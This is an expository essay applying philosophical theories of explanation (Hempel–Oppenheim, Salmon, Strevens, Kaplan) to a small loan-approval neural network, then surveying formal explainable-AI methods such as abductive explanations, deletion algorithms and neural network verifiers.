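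They add that the complexity of highly accurate networks is "not irrelevant in this way". The loan network is a small test of that claim. Its postcode weight is 0.2 and affects some scores, but any value above −0.5 and up to 0.5 would give the same 16 decisions. The exact value therefore adds to the network's complexity without making its decisions more accurate.

For a single applicant, we can leave out even more of the network. The first unit gives applicant (1,1,1,1) a value of 1.2, and the second unit can never go below 0, so the score is at least 0.7 whatever the second unit's weights are. The second unit gives 1, so the score is at least 0.5 whatever the first unit's weights are. We can therefore derive the approval without the details of one unit, whichever we choose, but we can't leave out the details of both at once. Across all applicants, the network needs both units. Removing the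 first would make it refuse the two applicants with a job and income but no savings, and removing the second would make it refuse the two with a job and savings but no income.

The claim therefore holds for this network's scores but not for its decisions. The four inputs show that accuracy doesn't guarantee that every weight matters, but they can't show how much of a large network is irrelevant to its decisions. The claim needs testing for each network and each explanandum.

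### Comparing probabilities

Salmon's first remedy was to ask whether a factor changes the probability of the outcome. At a meeting in 1963 he objected to explaining a patient's recovery from a cold by their taking vitamin C, since almost all colds clear up within a week anyway. Kyburg, commenting on Salmon's paper, noticed that deductive explanations had the same fault and gave the example of the hexed salt.

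Within a group *A*, a factor *C* is statistically relevant to an outcome *B* if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

Among men, the probability of pregnancy is 0 with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant. If all 16 possible applicants are equally common, the same comparison for the loan network gives these approval rates:

| Feature | Applicants with it | Applicants without it |
|---|---|---|
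| Steady job | 75% | 0% |
| High income | 50% | 25% |
| Savings | 50% | 25% |
| Postcode | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The comparison also identifies the bad law. Applicants with a job and a high income have an approval rate of 100 percent, and adding the postcode doesn't change that rate.

A full explanation on this model divides the population into cells with different probabilities of the outcome, such that no further factor changes the probability within a cell. It then states which cell the individual belongs to. The loan network needs only two cells. Applicants with a steady job and either income or savings have an approval probability of 1, and everyone else has a probability of 0. This fits Salmon's (1971) suggestion in *Statistical Explanation* that deductive explanation is a limiting case of inductive explanation.

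In a book review, Shalizi notes that a variable can be irrelevant altogether or only for certain values of the other variables. The postcode is irrelevant to every loan decision. Savings are irrelevant for applicants without a job, because the network always refuses them.

Real applicants are not spread evenly over the 16 types, so a postcode that makes no difference to the network can still look relevant. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants from the postcode have the combination of features that wins approval, but only 20 of 100 from elsewhere do. The approval rates are then 60 and 20 percent, and the postcode looks highly relevant. The difference disappears when an analyst compares applicants with the same job, income and savings. But if everyone from the postcode has savings and nobody else does, no such comparison is possible, and the analyst can't tell from the records which of the two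 features the network uses.

By 1984 Salmon had concluded that statistical relevance was not enough and that an explanation has to show how the outcome fits into a network of causal processes. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, argues that this does not solve the problem. If the witch touches the salt with her wand, she does interact with it. In his cleaner example, a pool player chalks her cue, which leaves a blue spot on the cue ball as it strikes. The cue ball then knocks the eight ball into a pocket. The cue gave the ball both its momentum and the spot, and the ball carried both, so tracing the causal processes does not show that only the momentum mattered.

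The same is true of the postcode. An engineer can follow its signal through a weight into the first unit and on to the score, which proves that the postcode influenced the calculation but not that it influenced the decision.

### Changing a factor and running the network again

Hitchcock observes that judgements of a factor's relevance closely follow judgements about what would have happened without it. For example, the salt would have dissolved without the spell, and we judge the spell irrelevant. James Woodward developed this idea into a theory of causal explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes. On this account, *C* causes *E* if some possible intervention on *C* would change *E* or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation that can affect *E* only through *C*, as in a randomised experiment.

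An explanation must also show how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. A physicist who uses Coulomb's law to explain the electric field around a long, charged wire can also work out the field for a different charge or for a wire bent into a loop. The wire's colour does not belong in the explanation, because changing it would not change the field.

Neural networks suit this method well. An engineer can change one entry in an application, keep the rest fixed and run the network again. Even if every past applicant from the postcode had savings, the engineer can enter one who has none. For applicant (1,1,1,1), the results are:

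| Entry changed to 0 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | approve |
| Postcode | 1.5 | approve |
| Income | 0.7 | approve |
| Savings | 0.7 | approve |
| Job | −0.3 | refuse |
| Income and savings | −0.3 | refuse |

Income and savings can each substitute for the other, so changing one entry at a time makes both look as irrelevant as the postcode. Someone who concluded that only the job mattered would predict approval for an applicant with a job and nothing else, but the network refuses that applicant.

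The remedy is to change a factor under different settings of the others. With savings set to 0, income decides the outcome. Switching the postcode leaves the decision the same in all eight combinations of job, income and savings. This test is complete, but the number of runs it needs doubles with every extra yes-or-no feature. With 30 features, testing one of them would take more than 500 million pairs of runs.

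It also answers a more general question than the original one. A feature that matters under some setting belongs in an account of the network's rule, but it may be irrelevant to the decision about a particular applicant. Savings, for example, matter to the rule, but they don't explain why an applicant with a job, a high income and no savings was approved.

The engineer's test also shows only how the network responds to a changed entry on a form, which may differ from what would happen to an applicant who lost their job. Setting the job entry to 0 while income stays at 1 describes an unemployed person with a high income, but someone who lost their job would probably lose the income too.

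### Removing premises until the derivation breaks

Michael Strevens's approach keeps the derivation and tests what it can do without. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, adapts an older theory by John Mackie, in which a cause is a part of some sufficient condition that the condition cannot do without. The procedure is as follows:

1. Write down true premises that together entail the explanandum.
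2. Remove one of them.
3. If the explanandum still follows, leave the premise out. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Continue until no remaining premise can go.

Removing a premise is different from denying it. In Strevens's example, a prince breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it. Removing the premise about gravity leaves the strength of gravity open rather than setting it to zero. The remaining premises then allow gravity to be strong enough to pull the ball to the ground before it reaches the jar. They no longer guarantee that the jar breaks, so gravity stays in the explanation.

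The reviewer starts with L1 to L4, the four facts about applicant (1,1,1,1), and the premise that every entry is 0 or 1. Removing the postcode and then savings leaves a steady job and a high income, which still guarantee approval. Neither of these can be removed without losing that guarantee. Removing income instead of savings leaves a steady job and savings, so the postcode appears in neither set.

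The premise about permitted entries does make a difference. If the software accepted −10 as a postcode, the first unit would output 0 for an applicant with a job and a high income, and the network would refuse that applicant if they had no savings. A job and savings guarantee approval whatever number is in the postcode field, but a job and a high income guarantee it only if that number is above −2.5. An explanation that leaves a feature open is therefore definite only if it states which values the feature can take.

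Backup causes are less of a problem here than when an engineer changes one entry at a time. In another version of the jar story, the sultan's mother stands ready to throw her own cannonball if the prince misses. The jar would have broken without his throw, but his throw still counts as a cause, because there is a set of true premises that leaves her out and entails the breakage only if his throw is included. Likewise, income and savings each count because each is needed in one of the two sets. Computer scientists have developed algorithms that eliminate premises in this way, and they call the results abductive explanations.

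Income and savings resemble another of Strevens's cases even more closely. Two guards throw scimitars at an intruder, and both blades pierce the heart at the same moment. Strevens suggests also replacing premises with vaguer ones wherever the conclusion still follows. This leaves the premise that a scimitar struck the heart, without specifying which guard threw it. For the loan, it leaves "a steady job, and either income or savings", which is arguably the best short answer to give the applicant.

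Such "either–or" premises need a limit. Under Strevens's later theory, the kairetic account, an explanation of a broken window cannot group rocks with sonic booms, because the possible causes must be similar at the level of fundamental physics. Critics find that standard vague, and it gives little help with a network in which income works through one unit and savings work through the same kind of arithmetic but with different weights. Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, would base similarity on whichever classification best organises what people know about causes.

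### Premises that only look necessary

Elimination has a more serious weakness, which Strevens himself describes. Anyone can make an irrelevant fact necessary by rewriting the premises. To make the postcode necessary, replace "the applicant has a steady job" with two statements:

- The applicant's address is in the postcode.
- Either the applicant's address is not in the postcode, or the applicant has a steady job.

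Both are true of applicant (1,1,1,1), and together they entail that the applicant has a steady job. Once the premises leave out savings, the approval no longer follows without the postcode. The law about applicants with income, a job and the postcode has the same effect, but less obviously.

Strevens responds by requiring each step of the derivation to match a step in the causal process that produced the outcome. No physical process leads from a sneeze, through an "either–or" statement, to a poisoned cup of wine. This requirement is easier to apply to a network than to most other things, because the network's steps are written down. None of the loan network's steps, L1 to L4, is a rule about people with a job, income and a certain postcode. A reviewer who finds such a rule in a derivation should replace it with the weights it came from before removing any premises.

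Hall argues that even this requirement cannot always separate a real cause from a backup that never acted. His example is a diagram of five "neurons", and a small network with two yes-or-no inputs, *p* and *q*, can reproduce it:

B = ReLU(p − q)

D = ReLU(q)

output = B + D

When both inputs are 1, B is 0 and D is 1, so the whole output comes from *q* through D. *p* is only a backup, which would have acted through B if *q* had been 0. But setting either input to 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the other input is, so elimination treats the two alike. Changing either input alone doesn't distinguish them either, because the output stays at 1.

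Strevens usually answers that a backup could entail the outcome only with the help of a false premise, such as "nothing stopped the mother's cannonball". Here the derivation needs no false premise, because the wiring guarantees the output whether or not the backup acts. An engineer has to intervene inside the network to tell the inputs apart. Forcing B to 0 changes nothing, while forcing D to 0 removes the output. Somebody who wants to know which inputs were enough can ignore this difference, but it matters to an auditor who wants to know which one the network used.

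### Running the check

A reviewer can test an explanation of a decision for irrelevant premises in this order:

1. Replace any summary rule with the weights and operations it came from, and state the permitted values of each input.
2. Leave one stated reason open at a time and see whether the decision still follows. If it does, leave that reason out and continue.
3. Start again and remove the reasons in a different order, to find backups.
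4. Change any feature that never survived removal, under several settings of the others.

An explanation fails if the decision still follows when one of the stated reasons is left unspecified. Suppose a lender says it approved a loan because of the applicant's job, income and postcode. This explanation fails because the job and income are enough for approval, whatever the postcode. An explanation that gives only the job and income passes, but the lender would be wrong to add that the income was necessary, since savings would have been enough in its place.

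In a large network, a reviewer usually cannot try every setting. One changed decision proves that a feature can matter, but showing that it never matters requires a proof that covers the untested cases.

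## Finding derivations that would work for any fact

Some derivations need every one of their premises and still explain nothing, because the same recipe would have produced a derivation of any other fact. Leaving out premises one at a time can show that a postcode did nothing to secure an approval, but it cannot detect this problem. In 1961, three logicians built such derivations to show that Hempel and Oppenheim's exact definition of explanation was too loose. Their work is a triviality result, a proof that a definition lets almost anything explain almost anything.

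### The formal definition

After stating their four conditions informally, Hempel and Oppenheim defined explanation exactly for a small artificial language. It has names, predicates for properties and relations, and words such as "not", "or", "if", "all" and "some". It can't handle real numbers, so nobody could write the loan network's weights in it, but it can express the entries on an application and rules such as "the network approves everyone who has a steady job and savings".

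In this language an explanans has two parts, a general statement T and a statement C about particular things. The explanandum E is also about particular things. A basic sentence is a simple statement such as "the applicant has savings", or the denial of one. T and C explain E if they meet these conditions:

1. T is general and is not equivalent to any statement about particular things.
2. T and C together entail E.
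3. T is compatible with at least one set of basic sentences that entails C but not E.
4. T and C are true, and T either names no particular thing or follows from true general statements that name none.

Take the rule about jobs and savings as T, and "the applicant has a steady job and savings" as C. The basic sentences "the applicant has a steady job" and "the applicant has savings" entail C. They don't entail the approval without the rule, and they don't contradict the rule, so the explanation passes. (The language excludes predicates that refer to one particular object, so "the network" has to mean any network with these weights.)

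The third condition excludes disguised self-explanation. Without it, the law that all metals conduct heat well could explain why Mount Everest is snowcapped. Let S be "if the Eiffel Tower is metal, it conducts heat well", which follows from the law. Let C be "if S, then Mount Everest is snowcapped". Together, S and C entail that Everest is snowcapped. C is true because Everest is snowcapped, and C doesn't entail this without the law. But because S follows from the law, anyone who accepts the law can establish C only by finding out whether Everest is snowcapped, so nobody could have used this argument to predict the snow. The third condition excludes the argument because any basic sentences that entailed C without entailing that Everest is snowcapped would have to entail that S is false, which contradicts the law.

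A blunter remedy would be to forbid C and E from having any content in common. Hempel and Oppenheim proved that this would exclude nearly every explanation of a particular fact. "The network approves the applicant" is equivalent to the following two statements taken together:

- If the applicant has a steady job and savings, the network approves the applicant.
- Either the applicant has a steady job and savings, or the network approves the applicant.

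The "if" statement follows from the rule alone, and the "either–or" statement, which follows from the application alone, is content that C and E share. Every explanation of a particular fact splits in this way, so the definition targets only the cases in which nobody could verify C without verifying E.

### How a law about light "explains" a loan approval

The definition stood for 13 years, until Eberle, Kaplan and Montague (1961), in *Hempel and Oppenheim on Explanation*, proved several theorems showing that under it almost any theory can explain almost any statement about particular things. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, sets out one of their constructions line by line. It starts from any true law of the form "everything is F", where F is unrelated to the fact to be explained.

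For the loan network, let the letters have these meanings:

- Fx: *x* never travels faster than light
- Gx: *x* is left-handed
- Hx: the network approves *x*
- *a*: the applicant
- *b*: the Moon

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". The law, a weaker law that follows from it, and the particular premise are:

T = ∀x Fx

T′ = ∀x∀y[Fx ∨ (Gy → Hy)]

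C = (Fb ∨ ¬Ga) → Ha

T′ states that, for any two things, either the first never travels faster than light or, if the second is left-handed, the network approves it. This is true because its first alternative always holds. C states that if the Moon never travels faster than light, or the applicant is not left-handed, then the network approves the applicant. This is true because the network did approve the applicant. The approval now follows from T′ and C:

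1. Apply T′ to the Moon and the applicant. This gives Fb ∨ (Ga → Ha).
2. Suppose that Fb holds. Then the "if" part of C holds, so Ha follows.
3. Suppose instead that Ga → Ha holds. If the applicant is left-handed, Ha follows at once. If not, the "if" part of C holds, and Ha follows from C.
4. Ha therefore follows in every case.

C alone does not entail Ha. If the Moon travelled faster than light and the applicant were left-handed, the "if" part of C would be false, and C would be true whatever the network decided.

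The same imaginary case shows that the argument meets the third condition. The basic sentences ¬Fb and Ga entail C but not Ha. They are also compatible with T′, since all three statements would be true if the Moon outran light and the network approved every left-handed person. The original law T rules out ¬Fb, so the construction needs the weaker T′. As Salmon points out, this is why T′ and not T is the official explanans.

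The argument uses no facts about light, loans or left-handedness, so it also works for other laws and facts. Salmon's version derives the fact that Carl Hempel is male from the law that everyone is imperfect. He adds that the diminishing marginal utility of money would yield a theory that "explains" the explosion of the Challenger space shuttle. If the network had refused the applicant, replacing H with ¬H throughout would have given an equally good derivation of the refusal, because the new version of T′ also follows from the law about light.

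### Kaplan's diagnosis

Kaplan (1961), in *Explanation Revisited*, traced the fault to the missing word "true" in the third condition. The condition requires a possible set of basic sentences that would verify C, but it doesn't require the set to be true. In the construction, the set includes the false sentence "the Moon travels faster than light".

Kaplan showed that this gap lets anyone turn a false reason into an acceptable one. Suppose the network approves an applicant who has a steady job and a high income but no savings. "The applicant has a steady job and savings" is false, so it cannot explain the approval. But consider this premise:

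Either the applicant has a steady job and savings, or the network approves the applicant.

This sentence is true because the network approved the applicant. Together with the rule about jobs and savings, it entails the approval. It also meets the third condition, because the verifying set can include the false sentence "the applicant has savings". The lender has "explained" the approval by savings the applicant doesn't have. The construction with the Moon works the same way, since C is equivalent to "either the Moon travels faster than light and the applicant is left-handed, or the network approves the applicant".

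Kaplan also proposed three requirements for any definition of explanation:

- If a theory explains a fact, any stronger theory that entails it explains the fact too. For example, if the rule about jobs and savings explains an approval, so does the network's full rule.
- If a theory explains some facts, it also explains whatever follows logically from them.
- In at least one language, some theory explains one true particular fact but not another, where neither fact is a truth of logic.

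The 1948 definition meets the last requirement but neither of the other two. The law about light shows why the definition fails the first. T′ explains the approval, and T entails T′, so T should explain the approval too. By the same reasoning, T would explain every fact unrelated to light. The definition avoids this result only because T fails the third condition, and it is hard to see why strengthening a law should reduce what it explains.

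Kaplan's replacement works in two stages. A theory T *directly* explains E if all of the following hold:

1. C is a list of true basic sentences joined by "and".
2. E is a basic sentence, or several joined by "or".
3. T and C together entail E.
4. C alone does not entail E.

A theory then explains any particular statement that follows from the statements it directly explains. This definition meets all three requirements and excludes both bad arguments above. Their particular premises are compound statements whose truth depends on the approval, but Kaplan allows only plain facts such as "the applicant has a steady job". Adding the plain fact that the Moon never travels faster than light doesn't help, because T′ then gives no information about the applicant.

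Kaplan had doubts about his second requirement. Suppose the rule about jobs and savings explains an approval. Kaplan had no clear intuition about whether it also explains why the applicant "has savings or gets approved". This statement follows from the approval, but deriving it from the rule would use the premise that the applicant has savings, which entails the statement without the rule. He kept the requirement, partly because it was the most natural protection against another of the 1961 theorems.

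In 1976, Peter Gärdenfors raised another odd consequence of the requirement. The network's approval entails "the network approves the applicant or it is raining in Lima", so a theory that explains the approval also explains this statement, whether or not it is raining there.

### Kim's conditions and Morgan's result

Jaegwon Kim tried a smaller repair in 1963, adding two conditions to the 1948 definition. Salmon describes one of them. Rewrite C as a series of "or" statements joined by "and", a form that logicians call conjunctive normal form. The explanandum must not entail any statement in the series. For the law about light, C becomes:

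(¬Fb ∨ Ha) ∧ (Ga ∨ Ha)

Ha entails both parts, so this condition rules out the argument. It also rules out the false reason about savings, which becomes "the applicant has a steady job or gets approved" and "the applicant has savings or gets approved".

Morgan (1970) proved in *Kim on Deductive Explanation* that, even with both of Kim's conditions added, the 1948 definition can still be trivialised in a way very similar to the original one.

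Salmon treats the 1961 theorems as a defect that Kaplan and Kim could fix with "technical tinkering". He compares it to the Everest example, which Hempel and Oppenheim had noticed and dealt with before they published. The theorems do leave the general idea of explanation by laws untouched, and no human reader would accept the argument about the Moon. But Morgan's result counts against Kim's version as an example of a successful fix. The loophole also matters more when software does the checking. A program that searches for any derivation meeting a formal definition will not reject absurd ones, and a program that favours short derivations may well choose a padded premise over the weights of a large network.

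### Restricting the deductions instead

Salmon blames these failures on the rule of addition, which allows anyone to infer "p or q" from "p", whatever *q* is. T′ comes from T by addition, and C comes from the approval in the same way. He notes that relevance logics, which are designed to keep irrelevant material out of inferences, exclude such steps. But the best-known relevance logics, by Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap, keep addition and instead give up the inference from "p or q" and "not q" to "p", which most people would regard as harmless.

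*Relevant Deduction* (Schurz, 1991) keeps classical logic and adds a separate test of relevance. A valid deduction is relevant unless some part of its conclusion could be replaced by any statement at all and the deduction would still be valid. The step from "the network approves the applicant" to "the network approves the applicant or it is raining in Lima" fails the test, because any statement could replace the one about rain. Anyone who applies this test to explanations must therefore give up Kaplan's second requirement.

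The test also rejects both steps that added unrelated material to the premises in the 1961 construction. The step from T to T′ would work with any predicates in place of "is left-handed" and "the network approves". The step from the approval to C would work with any statements in place of those about the Moon and the applicant's left hand.

Schurz later extended the idea to premises, by asking whether any single occurrence of a predicate in them could be exchanged in this way. But the finished derivation from T′ and C passes the test for both premises and conclusion, since exchanging any one occurrence of F, G or H makes it invalid. A reviewer can therefore detect the padding only by asking where T′ and C came from. The rule that the network approves everyone with a high income, a steady job and a certain postcode also passes, just as it passes a test that deletes one premise at a time.

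A chain of relevant steps can add up to an irrelevant deduction. For example, "(p or q) and r" entails "p or (q and r)", which entails "(p or q) and (p or r)". Both steps are relevant, but the direct deduction from the first statement to the last is not. The *p* in "p or r" could be replaced by any statement, because *r* alone is enough. Checking every line of a computation trace for relevance would therefore not establish that the whole trace is relevant.

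Also, no general procedure can list all and only the relevant deductions of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". A deduction is relevant only if certain other deductions are invalid, and no general method can confirm invalidity whenever it holds. This is not an obstacle for networks with a few yes-or-no inputs, because a computer can check every case.

### Deriving a regularity from itself

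All these definitions cover only particular facts. Hempel and Oppenheim left out explanations of general regularities because of a problem they describe in a footnote and could not solve. Kepler's laws describe how planets move, and Boyle's law relates the pressure and volume of a gas. Joining them with "and" gives a stronger law that entails Kepler's laws, but nobody would say that it explains them. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation also entail Kepler's laws (given the usual idealisations), and physicists regard that derivation as an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that Newton's laws are more comprehensive in some way the combined law is not, but they had no criterion for comparing the two.

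Friedman (1974) likewise holds in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that one description of a phenomenon can entail another without explaining it. He and Philip Kitcher tried to account for the difference through unification, the idea that a good explanation reduces how much people have to accept separately.

Many questions about networks are of this general kind. A network's accuracy on 1,000 particular test images is a very long statement about particular things, so in principle a definition like Kaplan's could cover it. Its accuracy on all the images it might receive is a regularity. An argument in the style of Kepler and Boyle would be:

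- The network classifies 90 percent of images correctly, and ReLU never returns a negative number.
- Therefore the network classifies 90 percent of images correctly.

Deleting the part about ReLU exposes the circle. But a small change makes both parts necessary:

- ReLU never returns a negative number.
- If ReLU never returns a negative number, the network classifies 90 percent of images correctly.
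- Therefore the network classifies 90 percent of images correctly.

Both premises are true if the network is that accurate. The argument is valid and mentions a real part of the network, and without either premise it would no longer be valid. A more technical "if" premise, about the number of layers or the smoothness of the function, could be mistaken for an insight. We can detect this by asking how anyone knows the premise is true. If the only evidence is the measured accuracy, the premise just restates the fact to be explained, with a condition attached.

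This adapts Hempel and Oppenheim's idea about verification to general premises, though their definition does not apply it there. A long or unilluminating proof can still pass. For example, a proof that the loan network approves 6 of 16 possible applicants can calculate all 16 scores from the weights. This proof is not circular, even if it compresses little, because we can read the weights without knowing how many applicants are approved. The same question applies to arguments that only estimate a network's accuracy, since an argument that assumes the correct estimate will always score well.

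### Which premise would have to change?

A lender might tell an applicant, "The system approved you because you match the profile of a successful applicant." This may be a good explanation if the lender can define the profile without mentioning the system's decisions, for instance as "a steady job and savings". But if "matching the profile" just means getting a high enough score from the system, the sentence restates the approval, and the lender could have explained a refusal equally well by saying that the applicant didn't match.

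A reviewer can test for this by supposing that the network had produced the opposite output. The conclusion would then be false, so if the derivation is valid, at least one premise would be false too. The reviewer should ask which one, and whether anyone could establish that premise without looking at the output.

| Argument for the approval | What would have to differ for a refusal | How to establish it |
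|---|---|---|
| Computation trace | A weight, the threshold or an entry | Read the network's file or the application |
| Law about light | C | Look at the decision |
| Undefined "profile" | Whether the applicant matches | Look at the decision |

The trace passes because no correct calculation from the same weights, threshold and entries ends in "refuse". The other two arguments fail because each separates approval from refusal with a premise that only someone who already knows the outcome would have.

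An untrained network provides a second comparison. Before training, a network's weights are usually random. Suppose that the two units of the loan network began like this, with the same formula for the score:

h1 = ReLU(0.3a − 0.5b + 0.1d + 0.2)

h2 = ReLU(0.4c − 0.2b − 0.1)

For applicant (1,1,1,1), each unit gives 0.1, the score is −0.3, and this network refuses the applicant. Its computation trace contains different weights from the other network's and ends in a different decision. By contrast, the explanation "the first layer combines the applicant's features, and the output layer adds up the results" is true of both networks, so it cannot explain why one approves the applicant and the other refuses.

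The comparison works only if the fact being explained is false of the untrained network. For example, neither network's second unit can return a negative number, and the definition of ReLU correctly explains why in both cases. But if the fact results from training, an explanation that fits random weights equally well has left out what training changed. The comparison is especially important for claims that a network runs a particular algorithm, because without limits on how researchers translate activations into the algorithm's variables, even a random network can appear to run it.

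## Computing a minimal set of input features that guarantees the decision

The absurd derivations of 1961 were possible because anyone could pick any true sentence as a premise. A program that searches for explanations needs a narrower choice. One approach keeps the network and the range of permitted inputs fixed and lets the program choose only which entries of the input to state, so it cannot add an unrelated premise about the Moon. For applicant (1,1,1,1), the program can state or omit the income, job, savings and postcode, and the approval has to follow from whatever it states.

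Computer scientists call this field formal explainable AI.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Let *f* be the function from inputs to decisions, and let *v* be the input whose decision needs explaining. A set X of features is sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the decision:

For every permitted input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in X, then f(x) = f(v).

All the features together are always sufficient. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set.

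A contrastive explanation is a set Y of features that could have changed the decision if they had been different:

There is a permitted input x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v).

Again, no smaller set inside Y may have this property.

*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) applies both definitions to finite automata, simple machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. One of the paper's machines accepts the word "bbbbb". The third letter alone is an abductive explanation, because the machine accepts every five-letter word with a "b" in third place. A trace of the run is correct at every step but doesn't show which letters are enough. It reaches an accepting state after two letters, so a reader might take the first two letters to be the reason.

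### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find an abductive explanation resembles Strevens's elimination procedure, with input features in place of premises:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any permitted value, along with any features that are already free.
3. Call a verifier, a program that determines whether some permitted input now changes the decision.
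4. If the decision can't change, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again.
5. Repeat until each feature has had a turn.

For applicant (1,1,1,1), testing the features in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* goes like this:

| Feature tested | Features still fixed | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income *a* | *b*, *c*, *d* | 0.7 | leave free |
| Job *b* | *c*, *d* | −0.5 | fix again |
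| Savings *c* | *b*, *d* | −0.3 | fix again |
| Postcode *d* | *b*, *c* | 0.5 | leave free |

The algorithm returns {*b*, *c*}, a steady job and savings. If it tests the features in reverse order, it frees the postcode and the savings first and returns {*a*, *b*}, a high income and a steady job.

One pass over the features is enough. If freeing the job feature could change the decision early in the pass, it still could after more features are freed, because freeing features only adds possible inputs.

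Both answers are correct and minimal, but the order in which a programmer happened to list the features determines which one the applicant hears.

### How the two kinds of explanation fit together

For applicant (1,1,1,1), the contrastive explanations are {*b*} and {*a*, *c*}, the two sets of changes that would turn the approval into a refusal.

Each abductive explanation contains at least one feature from every contrastive one. This has to be so. If a set fixed nothing in {*a*, *c*}, both of those features would be free, and the decision could change. A set that shares a member with every set in a collection is a hitting set of that collection. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) establishes that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and the reverse. For this applicant:

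- The minimal sets that hit both {*b*} and {*a*, *c*} are {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*}.
- The minimal sets that hit both {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*} are {*b*} and {*a*, *c*}.

It follows that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation if and only if it belongs to some contrastive one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. The postcode belongs to neither, but an auditor can't conclude that from a single run. Income is also missing from {*b*, *c*}, yet it can affect the decision for this applicant. To rule out the postcode, the auditor has to find all the minimal sets or prove directly that switching the postcode never changes the decision.

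The duality also lets programmers search for abductive explanations by collecting contrastive explanations, which take fewer verifier calls to find, and then computing their hitting sets. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), a smallest hitting set of all the contrastive explanations is a smallest abductive explanation, and finding one this way is often more efficient than searching for it directly.

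### What a verifier does with a ReLU network

A verifier could check every possible applicant to the loan network, but there are too many possible 784-pixel images to check one by one, so for images it has to reason about many inputs at once.

Bound propagation requires the least computation. The verifier lets each free feature vary over its full range and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit could take. In the first query above, income is free and the other entries are 1. The sum inside the first unit is then *a* + 0.2, which lies between 0.2 and 1.2, and ReLU leaves that range unchanged. The second unit gives exactly 1. The score therefore lies between 0.7 and 1.7, so the network approves whatever the income.

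These ranges can be too wide, because the method ignores the fact that two units may share an input. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, give an example with one input x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and another, x₂, between 0.2 and 0.5. One output is the sum of two units:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The first unit can reach 1.2 and the second 0.5, so bound propagation gives a maximum of 1.7. The true maximum is 1.4, because the units peak at different values of x₂ (0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second). If the calculated ranges rule out a change of decision, the feature can safely be left free to vary; otherwise, the check is inconclusive.

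An exact verifier then goes on to constraint solving. A ReLU unit has only two modes: it passes its sum on unchanged or it outputs 0. For a unit with sum *s* and output *y*, where *s* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, a programmer can write both modes as linear inequalities with a switch *z* that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ s,  y ≤ u·z,  y ≤ s − l·(1 − z)

These inequalities force *y* to equal *s* when *z* is 1 and to equal 0 when *z* is 0. A solver for mixed integer linear programs, which are sets of linear constraints with some whole-number variables, combines the inequalities for every unit with the condition that the decision differs from the original, then searches for a solution. Any solution is an input that changes the decision. If none exists, the feature can be left free to vary.

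Other verifiers split the problem into cases themselves, a method known as branch and bound. In the example from Gomes and colleagues, if x₁ is at least x₂, the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 1.4. If x₁ is less than x₂, the second unit gives 0 and the output is at most 1.2. Two cases are enough here, but each additional undecided unit can double the number of cases.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that each of these queries is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed decision-changing input by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This is because ReLU units can carry out logical operations. The loan network's second unit, ReLU(b + c − 1), gives 1 only if *b* and *c* are both 1, so it works as an "and", and 1 − *b* works as a "not". These two operations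 are enough to turn any logical puzzle into a network whose decision can change only if the puzzle has a solution, and no known method solves all such puzzles quickly.

### Making the search faster

The deletion algorithm makes one verifier call per feature, so a 784-pixel image takes 784 calls. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes these calls as queries about the same network and input that differ only in which features are fixed, so a verifier can reuse work from one call in the next. Recent systems are also designed to reduce the computation per call or to free many features in one step.

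Gomes and colleagues run bound propagation first and call the exact solver only if the ranges are inconclusive. Even then the ranges help, because a unit whose sum is certainly positive or certainly negative doesn't need a switch. They tested 14 networks with up to 8 layers of up to 16 units, and let free features take any value in their range. On a network with 6 layers of 8 units, the total time to explain 20 MNIST images of handwritten digits fell from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds. For 180 smaller digit images and a network with 6 layers of 12 units, it fell from 3,505 to 376 seconds. The new method was slower on 8 of the 14 networks, mostly the smaller ones, because the extra step took more time than it saved. Both methods return the same explanations, but Gomes and colleagues don't report their sizes.

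Bassan and colleagues shrink the network instead. Their program merges units that behave alike and replaces them with a range wide enough to cover all their possible outputs. Any set of features sufficient for the shrunken network is then sufficient for the original. If a set fails because some input changes the shrunken network's decision, the program tests that input on the original. If the original's decision stays the same, the merging caused the failure, so the program restores some units and tries again. It starts with 10 percent of the units and adds 10 percent at a time.

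The table compares this method with the deletion algorithm on the full network. The sizes are the average number of pixels left in the explanation at the time limit, which is 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and 10,000 for GTSRB (photographs of traffic signs). The last two columns give the average time to finish.

| Images | Size, full network | Size, merged units | Time, full network | Time, merged units |
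|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 409 | 204 | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 449 | 308 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB | 502 | 231 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

The faster method returns smaller sets because it tests more pixels before the time limit. Given enough time, both methods would arrive at the same set.

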